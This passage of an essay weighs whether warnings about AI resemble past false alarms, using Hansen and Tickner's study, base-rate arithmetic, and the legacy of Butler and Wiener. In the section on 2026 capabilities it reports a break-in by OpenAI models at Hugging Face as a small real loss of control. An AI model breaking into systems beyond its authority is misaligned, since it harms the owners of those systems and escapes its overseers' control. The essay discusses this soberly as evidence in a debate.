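The most careful count, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, covers 88 health and environmental cases in which critics had accused governments of needless regulation. The criticism was clearly justified in only four: the American response to swine flu in 1976, the restrictions on saccharin and on food irradiation, and the reaction to a maize disease. About a third of the cases were real dangers, such as acid rain, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled.

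The study defines a false alarm narrowly. The Scientific Alliance objects, in an article on Cambridge Network, that a scare counts only if it led a government to regulate something. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism is therefore not among the study's four false alarms, although it frightened parents out of vaccinating their children. (The Alliance says the study treats the vaccine's safety as unsettled, but the study lists the claim as an alarm that led to no regulation.) The objection matters here because most warnings about machine intelligence led to no regulation either.

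Even if we leave out the unsettled third and count every other case that wasn't a real danger as a false alarm, about half of the remaining cases were real. That is a high proportion for a list that critics compiled as examples of needless fear. But Hansen and Tickner favour precaution, and other scientists might classify some of the cases differently.

An essay from the Social Science Research Council places warnings about AI alongside failed doomsday predictions, a record that looks much worse for the people who warn. Most of those predictions are religious and were based on scripture, not on evidence about a machine. The list would also look the same however dangerous the world had been, because nobody would be left to add a correct prediction of extinction. It is still a good reason to distrust anyone who predicts the exact day.

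The starting point matters even if people agree about the evidence. Suppose they agree that the evidence about AI is ten times as likely if the warnings are sound as if they are not. Someone who starts from coffee and the Walkman might give the warnings a 5 percent chance of being sound, or odds of 1 to 19. The evidence raises this to 10 to 19, or about 34 percent. Someone who starts from the health cases, at 50 percent, ends at about 91 percent. They can't tell from history which starting point to use, so they have to look more closely at AI itself.

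Yudkowsky compares people who resist a superhuman AI to a child playing against a chess program. McKenzie briefly replies that, unlike the real world, chess has fixed rules and a program can practise it millions of times. This is a better objection than the comparison with Ehrlich, and it doesn't depend on that comparison.

### What machines can do in 2026

In 1932 the best reply to the Alpha story was that no machine could do what the newspapers described. Samuel's 1950s program could beat him at checkers but do nothing else.

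By late 2026 a single AI system can hold a conversation, write and run software, and work through long tasks with little supervision. Anyone who doubts a warning now has to account for real events, such as the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face. That break-in was a small but real loss of control, though it doesn't show a machine that hates its makers. The newspapers of 1932 had no real loss of control to report, so they invented one.

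These abilities weaken the claim that warnings about AI resemble the old ones, because the resemblance is mostly in the headlines. They don't prove that AI will cause a catastrophe, since breaking into a computer is very different from defeating humanity. Some journalists told Weiss-Blatt that AI differs from other technologies. Matthew Hutson of The New Yorker said this is because it "can potentially have agency", meaning that it might act on its own.

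### Were the early warners prophets?

Other writers draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. If Butler and Wiener had the same worries that AI researchers have now, they may have foreseen what was coming. The Marginalian's *Moral Wisdom in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls Wiener's warning "prophetic", and even Pessimists Archive presents him as a forerunner of Geoffrey Hinton and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

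This conclusion also depends on selection. People remember the predictions that sound modern and forget the rest, such as Butler's belief that machines would treat people kindly and Wiener's suggestion that computers might need something like electric shock treatment. Selective quotation can make almost any prolific writer look prescient, or any warning look foolish.

Old and new warnings are similar partly because later writers took ideas from earlier ones. Wiener began his 1959 lecture with Butler's predictions, and Pessimists Archive says that Wiener's concerns have no doubt influenced his successors. This makes 160 years of warnings weaker evidence than the same number of independent warnings would be. Suppose one independent expert's warning triples the odds a reader gives to a danger. A second expert who reached the same view separately would triple them again, to nine times the original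 odds, but one who got it from the first expert's book would leave them unchanged.

Calling Wiener a prophet implies that he was right about what would happen, but repeating a worry doesn't show that it was correct. The label also makes the bad outcome sound more certain than he did. According to Vice, he said in 1949 that the outcome would depend on how stupidly people behaved, so he was describing a choice.

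Wiener deserves credit for the more specific claim, in the subtitle of his 1960 article, that machines might develop unforeseen strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers". His best example at the time was a game of checkers. Programmers now see such strategies regularly. They can test whether a given system can be corrected fast enough, which they couldn't learn from knowing that Wiener had worried about it first.
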